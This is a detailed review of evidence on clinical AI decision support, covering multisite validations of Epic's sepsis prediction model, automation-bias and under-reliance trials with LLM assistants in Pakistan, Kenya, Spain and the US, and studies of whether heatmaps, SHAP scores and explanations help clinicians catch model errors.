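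In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. To compare the health systems, they found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
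|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the old one at every site and threshold. At the same sensitivity, the old model's PPV was only 7% to 14%. This time the independent results also agreed with the AUROC Epic had reported, 0.83 to 0.86. When the researchers counted only scores recorded before clinicians acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

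Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a larger effect at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system that ran the second version without showing the scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.89 overall and did not change when they excluded scores recorded after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. The leak is much smaller than before, but some of it may remain.

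The new label does not fully solve the old problem either. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to health records identify suspected infection by looking for a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody tests or treats still does not count as a case. An alert can also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which makes a large distortion of this kind less likely.

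Many clinicians still work with the first version of the model. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version and more than 100 organisations used the first. A doctor who changes jobs may therefore find that "Epic sepsis score" alerts are correct about half as often as at the last hospital. Published averages can also understate the second version's accuracy. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model in a meta-analysis. Epic replied, reasonably, that most of the included studies had tested its first-generation models.

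### The same model with different patients

Retraining did not remove dataset shift. The four health systems ran the same product, tuned it in the same way, and got AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The two sites with the lowest values, Michigan and Oregon, are specialist centres with sicker patients and longer stays. An earlier study of the first version in nine hospitals similarly found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the researchers' suggestion that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

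Patients can differ just as much within one hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall figure was as high as 0.89 in large part because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency patients who went home, and a model can easily rank most of them below a septic patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A ward doctor who reads the overall figure will expect the model to discriminate better among ward patients than it does.

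The model's errors also vary with the patient's age. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. In patients under 34, it gave hardly any false alerts but missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases, though there were only 54 cases in this age group. A doctor who knew this would be slower to trust a low score in a feverish 25-year-old.

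Patients and clinical practice also change over time, so a model's performance can decline at a hospital where it once worked well. Detecting this decline requires monitoring after installation.

### A threshold that does not suit the ward

Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 from this model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, although the 0-to-100 scale makes the score look like a percentage. The same score also means different things at different sites. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37.

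Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. That threshold would have missed more than 40% of cases at Michigan, and at Emory it would have produced more false alerts than necessary for the same sensitivity. A nurse would see neither problem on the screen, which shows only whether there is an alert.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four systems, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% of encounters after the exclusions, compared with 6.4% in Oregon). A buyer who compared only AUROCs would have expected MetroHealth's alerts to be correct more often.

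Even these PPVs differ somewhat from what staff experience. Most studies compare a patient's highest score over the whole stay with whether that patient had sepsis, but a nurse has to decide at each alert whether the patient is about to become septic. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance both ways on the same patients. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. For individual predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues found higher AUROCs, 0.75 to 0.85, for individual predictions over 12 hours, perhaps because their sites had trained the model locally, but still estimated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in that time.

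Hospitals often respond by muting alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled the same mute, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct one. A doctor who does not know that alerts are muted may take eight hours without one as a sign that the patient is stable.

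### Missing and wrong inputs

The second version of the model cannot predict accurately in the first hour without a complete blood count result. On Epic's advice, the four-site study discarded first-hour scores calculated without one, which also excluded every patient who became septic in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, as the table shows. The reported sensitivity of 60% therefore applies only to the remaining patients. If the model gave no usable warning for the excluded patients, it caught about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases.

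Whether staff can see the limitation depends on how a hospital sets up its screens. A low score from incomplete data looks the same as one from a full set of results. A doctor who knew about the limitation could send the blood sample early or ignore the score until the result came back.

Software may also fill gaps in the record with default values. At Mass General Brigham, when the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the model used room air as the default. This is usually right, but if a nurse has started oxygen and not yet charted it, a normal blood-oxygen reading will make the patient appear healthier than they are. Dutta and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Staff can also enter inconsistent values, as with the ASA score in the surgical calculator.

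Large language models pose the same problem, but it is harder to see. A general-purpose chatbot works only from what the clinician types. If a doctor asks about a drug dose and leaves out the patient's kidney function, the answer may read as smoothly as one that took it into account, and there is no empty field to show what was missing. Mass General Brigham's engineers could find the room-air rule in the model's specification, but a doctor cannot look up what a chatbot assumed. This makes the omissions that Zahran and colleagues warn of hard to spot, although their warning does not include a count of the errors that have reached patients.

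### Measured harm and inferred harm

Most of the evidence above concerns missed cases and false alerts, which are errors by the tool. These errors harm a patient only if a clinician acts on them or fails to act because of them. In the Boston preprint, 399 of 1,049 sepsis cases had no score above the threshold in the eight hours before onset, but these misses harmed nobody because the hospitals were running the model silently. Staff at Nouis and colleagues' NHS trust caught the under-reading of blood cells, and there is no report of an injured patient there either.

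The 2021 Michigan study comes closer to showing harm. About 60% of the septic patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time, but nearly 700 had neither an alert nor timely treatment. Research cited by Dutta and colleagues links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. However, the Michigan study did not examine whether low scores reassured anyone, so it does not establish that the model caused the delays. Those patients might have waited just as long in a hospital without it. Obermeyer and colleagues measured an unfair allocation of help, and damage to patients' health is a plausible inference from their findings.

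Claims of benefit need the same care. Epic cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its model with a 4% reduction in mortality among sepsis patients, but an association does not rule out other causes. The four-site study of the new version was not designed to measure deaths. The best evidence comes from a randomised quality-improvement project in MetroHealth's emergency department. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that septic patients in the project received antibiotics almost an hour sooner and had shorter stays (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). Pharmacists as well as doctors received the warnings, so some of the gain may have come from having a second person ready to act.

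## How clinicians act on advice they cannot check

An electrocardiograph traces the heart's electrical activity and prints its own diagnosis, which a doctor should check against the trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites an older study of printouts with a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm or anti-clotting drugs. They could have caught the error by checking the trace. Clinicians often have much less information for checking a sepsis score or a chatbot's answer.

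Automation bias includes errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat that the patient does not have. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it, as when a nurse sees no sepsis alert and puts off checking a feverish patient. Researchers know less about errors of omission because it is easier to plant a wrong suggestion in an experiment than to show that the lack of an alert reassured someone, which the Michigan sepsis study, for example, could not do.

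### Turning down good advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of the physicians use an LLM. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it. The LLM working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it. The physicians who used the LLM could have reached better answers, but they either did not get those answers from it or did not accept them. Both the model and the doctors' familiarity with such tools are now dated, but under-reliance has also appeared in more recent work with real patients.

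Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the clinics' LLM tool, AI Consult. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback on a visit. They did so in about 60% of visits, and in many cases they did not act on feedback that was correct and useful.

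The second version reads the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The team first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable retracting it. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so the team made that threshold more lenient.

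Frequent alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which staff dismiss warnings with little or no thought because so many earlier ones were false or trivial. At Michigan, about seven in eight of the first Epic model's sepsis alerts were false, so a nurse who assumed that every alert was false would usually have been right. This habit saves time on most patients, but it also leads staff to dismiss correct alerts about patients who have sepsis.

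*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined what Penda's clinicians did after 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6%. Some clinicians may have had reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. The panel considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 of the 1,000 alerts, so errors of commission, in which clinicians follow bad advice, can explain few of the unjustified decisions. In most of them, clinicians did not follow good advice or followed only part of it.

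### A simple model of the clinician and the tool

A short formula shows how the two failures trade off. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *r* the chance that the clinician ends up right when the tool is right, and *s* the chance that the clinician ends up right when the tool is wrong. Then:

Team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s

Rejecting good advice lowers *r*, and following bad advice lowers *s*. Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases, *r* is 0.95 and *s* is 0.20. Cases where the tool is right contribute 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% to the team's accuracy, and cases where it is wrong add 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, for a total of 87.5%. Now suppose the hospital adds a warning that makes clinicians more sceptical. The table shows the team's accuracy if the warning affects only bad advice, and if it also makes clinicians reject some good advice. The last column repeats the calculation for a weaker tool.

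| Illustrative case | r | s | Team accuracy, tool right 90% of the time | Team accuracy, tool right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.95 | 0.20 | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Warning catches bad advice only | 0.95 | 0.60 | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| Warning also costs some good advice | 0.90 | 0.60 | 87.0% | 81.0% |

With the better tool, a warning that triples the clinician's success against bad advice still does slight harm if it lowers *r* by five points. This tool gives good advice nine times as often as bad, so a one-point fall in *r* cancels a nine-point rise in *s*. With the weaker tool, the same warning is clearly worth having.

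Information about an AI tool helps doctors only if it lets them tell good advice from bad. A banner saying that AI can make mistakes gives them no reason to doubt one output more than another. A finding about particular patients, such as the sepsis model's many missed cases among the young, is far more useful because doctors can distrust the scores for those patients and keep using the others.

The model counts every error as equally serious, although a missed case of sepsis is usually worse than an unnecessary blood test. It also does not show how often the clinician would have been right without the tool. Without that comparison, a low *s* does not prove automation bias, because a hard case may mislead both the clinician and the tool.

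### The Lahore trial of planted errors

A randomised trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences measured how bad LLM advice affects diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians in Pakistan, who took part between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

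Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. The researchers gave 22 physicians the model's original recommendations and gave the other 22 a version with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians had to give three possible diagnoses for each case, the findings for and against each, a top choice and up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which version.

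The group given unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. This measure also gave partial credit, with half marks for a clinically reasonable alternative to the best diagnosis, according to MedPath's copy of the trial record.

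About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The averages include the physicians who did not consult it, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training and are free to ignore it. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with a partly wrong assistant do worse than doctors with none.

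The size of the overall drop also depends on how many errors the researchers planted. If the two groups did equally well on the three vignettes without planted errors, the whole gap came from the other three, where physicians lost about 23 points each. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the same loss per error would lower the average score by about two points. These estimates are rough because physicians who notice one error may become warier of everything else. But applying the 14-point figure to a hospital tool assumes that the tool is wrong half the time.

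The trial also has limits common to experiments of this kind. The patients were fictitious, so no test result could contradict the diagnosis and a careless answer could not hurt anyone. The sample was small and came from one country. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists an enrolment of 50, but the results cover 44. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different elsewhere, though its direction agrees with most of the other experiments. Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues have since tested a nudge meant to make doctors check advice more closely when it is less accurate.

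### Mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have reached the same wrong answer without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, could estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed its suggestions. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctor could not see.

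When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. Most of the agreement therefore did not come from deference to the assistant. The remaining 17 percentage points may be automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. The errors were the assistant's own, not planted by the researchers as in the Lahore study.

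Overall, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the doctors without it could not look anything up. One of the study's three authors works for the assistant's maker.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. Accuracy with correct suggestions (*r* in the formula) therefore hardly differed between the groups,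 while accuracy with wrong ones (*s*) more than doubled with experience. No actual AI system made the suggestions, and the first ten encouraged more trust than the later ones warranted.

A more recent experiment seems to contradict this. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to look at 12 photographs each of skin conditions and give up to three diagnoses. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. With its help, the share of correct first diagnoses rose by about 21 percentage points, and when the AI was wrong, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers conclude that physicians resist bad advice.

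The conclusion that physicians resisted the tool's wrong advice is only partly justified. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the tool's wrong diagnosis would get the same score. Better evidence that physicians resisted the advice is that medical students relied on the AI more than they did in the same task.

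### What makes deference likelier

Automation bias increases as an output becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. In a trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), an LLM stated that a patient had a fever. One physician caught the mistake using only the temperature given in the vignette, 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is below the usual cut-off for fever. A ward nurse who sees a sepsis score of 14 has no comparable number to check it against.

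Less experienced clinicians are also more likely to defer to AI advice. In addition to the mammography results, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found in a simulation of breast-imaging decisions that radiology residents with more training were much less prone to automation bias. The sample was small, and the residents worked from written case descriptions rather than images. If long use of AI weakens clinicians' skills, it could also make them more prone to this bias.

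Low confidence is a plausible reason for the pattern, because a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis has less cause to defend it. But the experiments mostly compared levels of training or skill rather than confidence. Xu and colleagues found that physicians who deferred to the AI had been less accurate before they saw its advice. However, they classed a physician as deferential for getting no case right when the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such cases. A physician who did not know the conditions would often get all of those cases wrong without deferring to the AI.

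Clinicians' confidence can also rise without good reason. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of the physicians said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Yet among those who answered first and then saw the AI's advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell afterward in 8% of cases.

Fluent text may persuade people regardless of its content. *Augmentation or erosion* considers this plausible for clinicians but found no study that had tested it directly. The best evidence comes from a study in which Xu and colleagues asked 623 adults without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. When an LLM explained the AI's answer in prose, correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. When they saw only the answer and a confidence figure, correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6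 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. Physicians did not show this pattern, but they had a harder task and started with low accuracy, which would have hidden much of it.

Time pressure should make clinicians check advice less often. *Black Box Warning* quotes psychologists who argued, from experience in aviation, that automated cues make people less likely to make an effort to find other information. In the Kenyan clinics, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, which had to cover the history, the examination, the notes and any alerts. A tool can also add to the pressure, since consultations in the Spanish simulation took 10.7% longer with the AI assistant. But none of these trials compared doctors who were given different amounts of time, so they cannot show how much a shortage of time makes doctors defer to the advice.

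### Whether the advice comes first or second

People who see an answer before thinking about a question tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. This suggests that doctors should form their own view first. Xu and colleagues tested the idea by having some physicians diagnose each image before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer immediately. Seeing the answer first increased the share of physicians who deferred to the AI, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when an LLM had written an explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu called this deference a form of automation bias. By the end of the task, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

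Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the AI or the physician gives an opinion first. In their trial, 70 US physicians worked on up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4. The average score was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. Physicians' own first answers, using only conventional resources, averaged 75%. The three-point difference was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect differences below about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

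These results fit the formula. Early advice draws the doctor towards the tool's answer, which raises *r* and lowers *s*. The AI alone scored close to 90% on these vignettes, so the gain from good advice could easily outweigh the loss from bad advice. With a less accurate tool, or with patients unlike those it was built for, the loss could be larger than the gain. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians always commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, but neither experiment showed that this improves average accuracy. The recommendation makes more sense where nobody has tested the tool on local patients and it could make frequent errors.

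The order of answering also affects the LLM. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48% of the sampled cases when the physician entered them first, compared with 3% when the model went first. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers, but its list still shifted towards them. A doctor who enters a wrong diagnosis may therefore get it back and count it as confirmation, much like the doctor whose own order for blood cultures raises the sepsis score. A hospital could prevent the doctor and the model from anchoring on each other by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's opinion, and showing its answer only after the doctor has committed to one.

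### AI help in real clinics

Vignettes omit most of what happens in a clinician's working day. Sautmann and Schwartz (2026) observe in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that most evaluations of LLMs use past cases, and that fewer have tested them with real patient information or in realistic conditions. The two studies of Penda's AI Consult are among the exceptions.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some to clinicians with the tool and some to clinicians without it. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The diagnostic improvement amounts to about one fewer error for every 18 visits. Patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. During the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first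 response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. The team believes that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that set off alerts. Most of the team came from Penda and from OpenAI, which made the underlying model, so independent confirmation is important.

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues, most of whom work outside Penda, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The odds that reviewers judged the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 was also compatible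 with no effect.

The records may have improved more than the care did, because a clinician can satisfy a reviewer or an alert by writing a fuller note. Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, so a better diagnosis can do little to change the outcome within two weeks. And the tool could not help much when clinicians did not follow its advice. The trial did not measure how much each factor contributed.

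One secondary result may be a sign of omission. Of the patients assessed, clinicians with AI Consult classified 50% as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% in the other group. A green tick could reassure a clinician who would otherwise have looked further. The difference could equally be due to chance, since the trial compared many secondary outcomes. The investigators did not check whether the tool had shown no alert in these visits.

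### Missing information and missing attention

Better documentation can prevent only errors caused by missing information. The Lahore vignettes contained the clinical facts that physicians needed, and physicians who received unmodified advice scored highly on them. Those who followed planted errors had the same facts and had been trained on the limitations of LLMs. They did not know which three recommendations were wrong, so a general caution was not enough information. But some of them could probably have found the errors without more information, by paying closer attention when comparing the advice with the case.

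The mammography experiment misled readers about the tool's accuracy. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so readers had reason to expect near-perfect advice, but after that the tool was right 70% of the time. Telling them the true error rate might have made them more careful, but it would not have revealed which 12 suggestions were wrong. By the arithmetic above, extra caution could also have led them to reject some correct suggestions.

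Lack of information explains less in the Kenyan clinics. Each alert came with a reason and a suggested action, yet clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts. Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult had a larger effect after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it, which suggests that habit and motivation matter. However, the team was still adjusting the tool during the earlier period, so encouragement may not explain the whole increase.

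For predictive models in hospitals, undisclosed accuracy and frequent false alarms reinforce each other in leading clinicians to ignore alerts. A nurse who doesn't know how often a sepsis alert is correct learns to ignore it after many false alarms. Publishing the alert's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, would explain the false alarms but not reduce them. To give the nurse more time for each alert, the hospital would have to use that figure to change the alert threshold or decide which staff should receive the alerts.

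A trial could separate the effects of time and information by varying both. Researchers would tell half the clinicians specifically where the tool tends to fail, and give some clinicians in each half twice as long per case. If the information reduced errors only among those with extra time, a hospital that bought better documentation without changing workloads would gain little. The trials in Lahore and Kenya did not vary the time per case or what clinicians knew about the tool's failures.

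## Whether explanations and confidence displays help clinicians catch errors

Case-level explanations and confidence scores vary by patient, so unlike a general warning, they might help a doctor identify which outputs to doubt. They can help a doctor catch an error only if they look different when the tool is wrong and the doctor notices the difference.

Whether explanations of correct and incorrect outputs look different depends partly on whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually drove the output. Suppose a model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays mainly from a label that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of the image. A faithful heatmap would colour the corner, and a radiologist would see that something was wrong. An unfaithful one might colour the lung, which would look reasonable and hide the fault.

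### How the software produces an explanation

The usual explanation for an image-reading tool's output is a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI, 20 of which used a heatmap method called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the neural network, which holds a set of coarse grids of values that each respond to some pattern in the image. The software calculates how much the score for a finding such as pneumonia would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly, and gives the most influential grids the most weight. It then adds the weighted grids together, stretches the result over the X-ray and colours the highest values red.

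A simpler method, occlusion, covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. If the pneumonia score drops from 0.80 to 0.30 when the software covers the lower left lung, that area contributed to the score. Researchers can also test a Grad-CAM heatmap for faithfulness by covering its red area. If the score hardly changes, the heatmap has marked the wrong place.

Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the model found its evidence, so the radiologist still has to work out what the model responded to. Red over the lower lung could mark infection, fluid or the shadow of a nipple. Radiologists interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong complained of false alarms caused by nipple shadows.

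Tools that use health records more often show contribution scores, which divide the predicted risk among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. For example, a model with two inputs, fever and low blood pressure, might start from an average sepsis risk of 10%. It predicts 20% when only one of the two is filled in and 50% when both are. SHAP fills in the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the predicted risk.

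| Order | Fever adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 points | 30 points |
| Low blood pressure first | 30 points | 10 points |
| Average | 20 points | 20 points |

The screen would show a starting risk of 10% plus 20 points for each of the two inputs, for a total of 50%. The sum is exact, but neither input alone raised the risk by 20 points, so the display doesn't show how strongly the model reacts to the combination. Contribution scores also describe how the model calculated the risk, not what caused the illness. Paracetamol might lower the fever, and therefore the predicted risk, without treating the infection.

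A doctor can still learn from such a list. If it showed that the doctor's own order for blood cultures contributed most to a sepsis score, the doctor would know not to treat the score as a second opinion.

A confidence score usually comes from the final step of a neural network, which converts the raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers can be read as probabilities only if the model is well calibrated. Dataset shift can make them too high, and a doctor who takes them literally will then check too few findings. The score also does not measure whether the heatmap is in the right place, and an AI expert told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong that doctors need to understand this.

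LLMs generate their stated reasons the same way they generate the rest of their text, one fragment at a time. When the answer comes first, the reasons after it are written to fit it and may not match the calculation that produced it. When the model writes out step-by-step reasoning before the answer, known as a chain of thought, the steps can influence the answer because each new word depends on the text so far. But the steps may omit what mattered most. For example, a model could suggest pulmonary embolism because the doctor's question hinted at it, yet list only the patient's symptoms as its reasons.

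Citations can fail in several ways, although they look easier to check. The AI may invent an article, as Zahran and colleagues warned. The article may also be real but not support the claim, or support it only for a different kind of patient. A link to a real article rules out only the first problem, so the doctor has to read the article to rule out the others.

### The trial of deliberately biased models

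*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect against faulty models, as regulatory guidance had begun to recommend them for that purpose. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

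The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% on two vignettes without AI. They then saw six vignettes with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to receive image explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

| Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | Standard model | Biased model |
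|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Prediction with image explanation | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 of the roughly eleven points that clinicians lost, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is still possible, but even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

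According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians did not use this clue. To benefit from it, they had to notice colour over the bones, realise that bone density was a proxy for age, and discard the prediction. Few people who work on a general ward have practised this. The trial therefore suggests that an explanation can reveal a fault without protecting the patient.

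### Image explanations since then

Clinicians usually like explanations. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, nearly half of them from 2025. The table shows their findings for each outcome, counting only the studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trusted the tool more | 33 | 73% |
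| Clinicians found the explanation useful for decisions about care | 22 | 91% |
| Diagnostic decisions improved | 34 | 68% |
| Clinicians relied less on wrong outputs | 6 | 33% |

The 68% figure for diagnostic decisions is too high. The review counts as positive a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The heatmap added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When it led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

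Other careful studies in the review also give little support for heatmaps. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer found the output harder to understand when explanations were more detailed, and their accuracy fell. In another, 45 emergency department physicians received Grad-CAM heatmaps with AI readings of chest X-rays during routine work on COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. A different study of real patients, at three centres, reported a significant improvement, so the specialty and the design of the display may matter.

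The evidence on wrong outputs is both limited and poor. In one of the six studies that measured it, ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI misclassified them. In a larger experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without added numbers. The review discusses this experiment but does not count it because people had drawn the explanations by hand. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at the explanations no more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which may be one reason the heatmaps did not help.

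Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about two other kinds of explanation. Example-based methods show similar past cases or how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Concept-based methods express the result in terms doctors already use, such as anatomical landmarks. In one study, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases, without becoming complacent. In another, ten readers saw the evidence for and against each diagnosis and became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. Only these two of the six studies found a protective effect.

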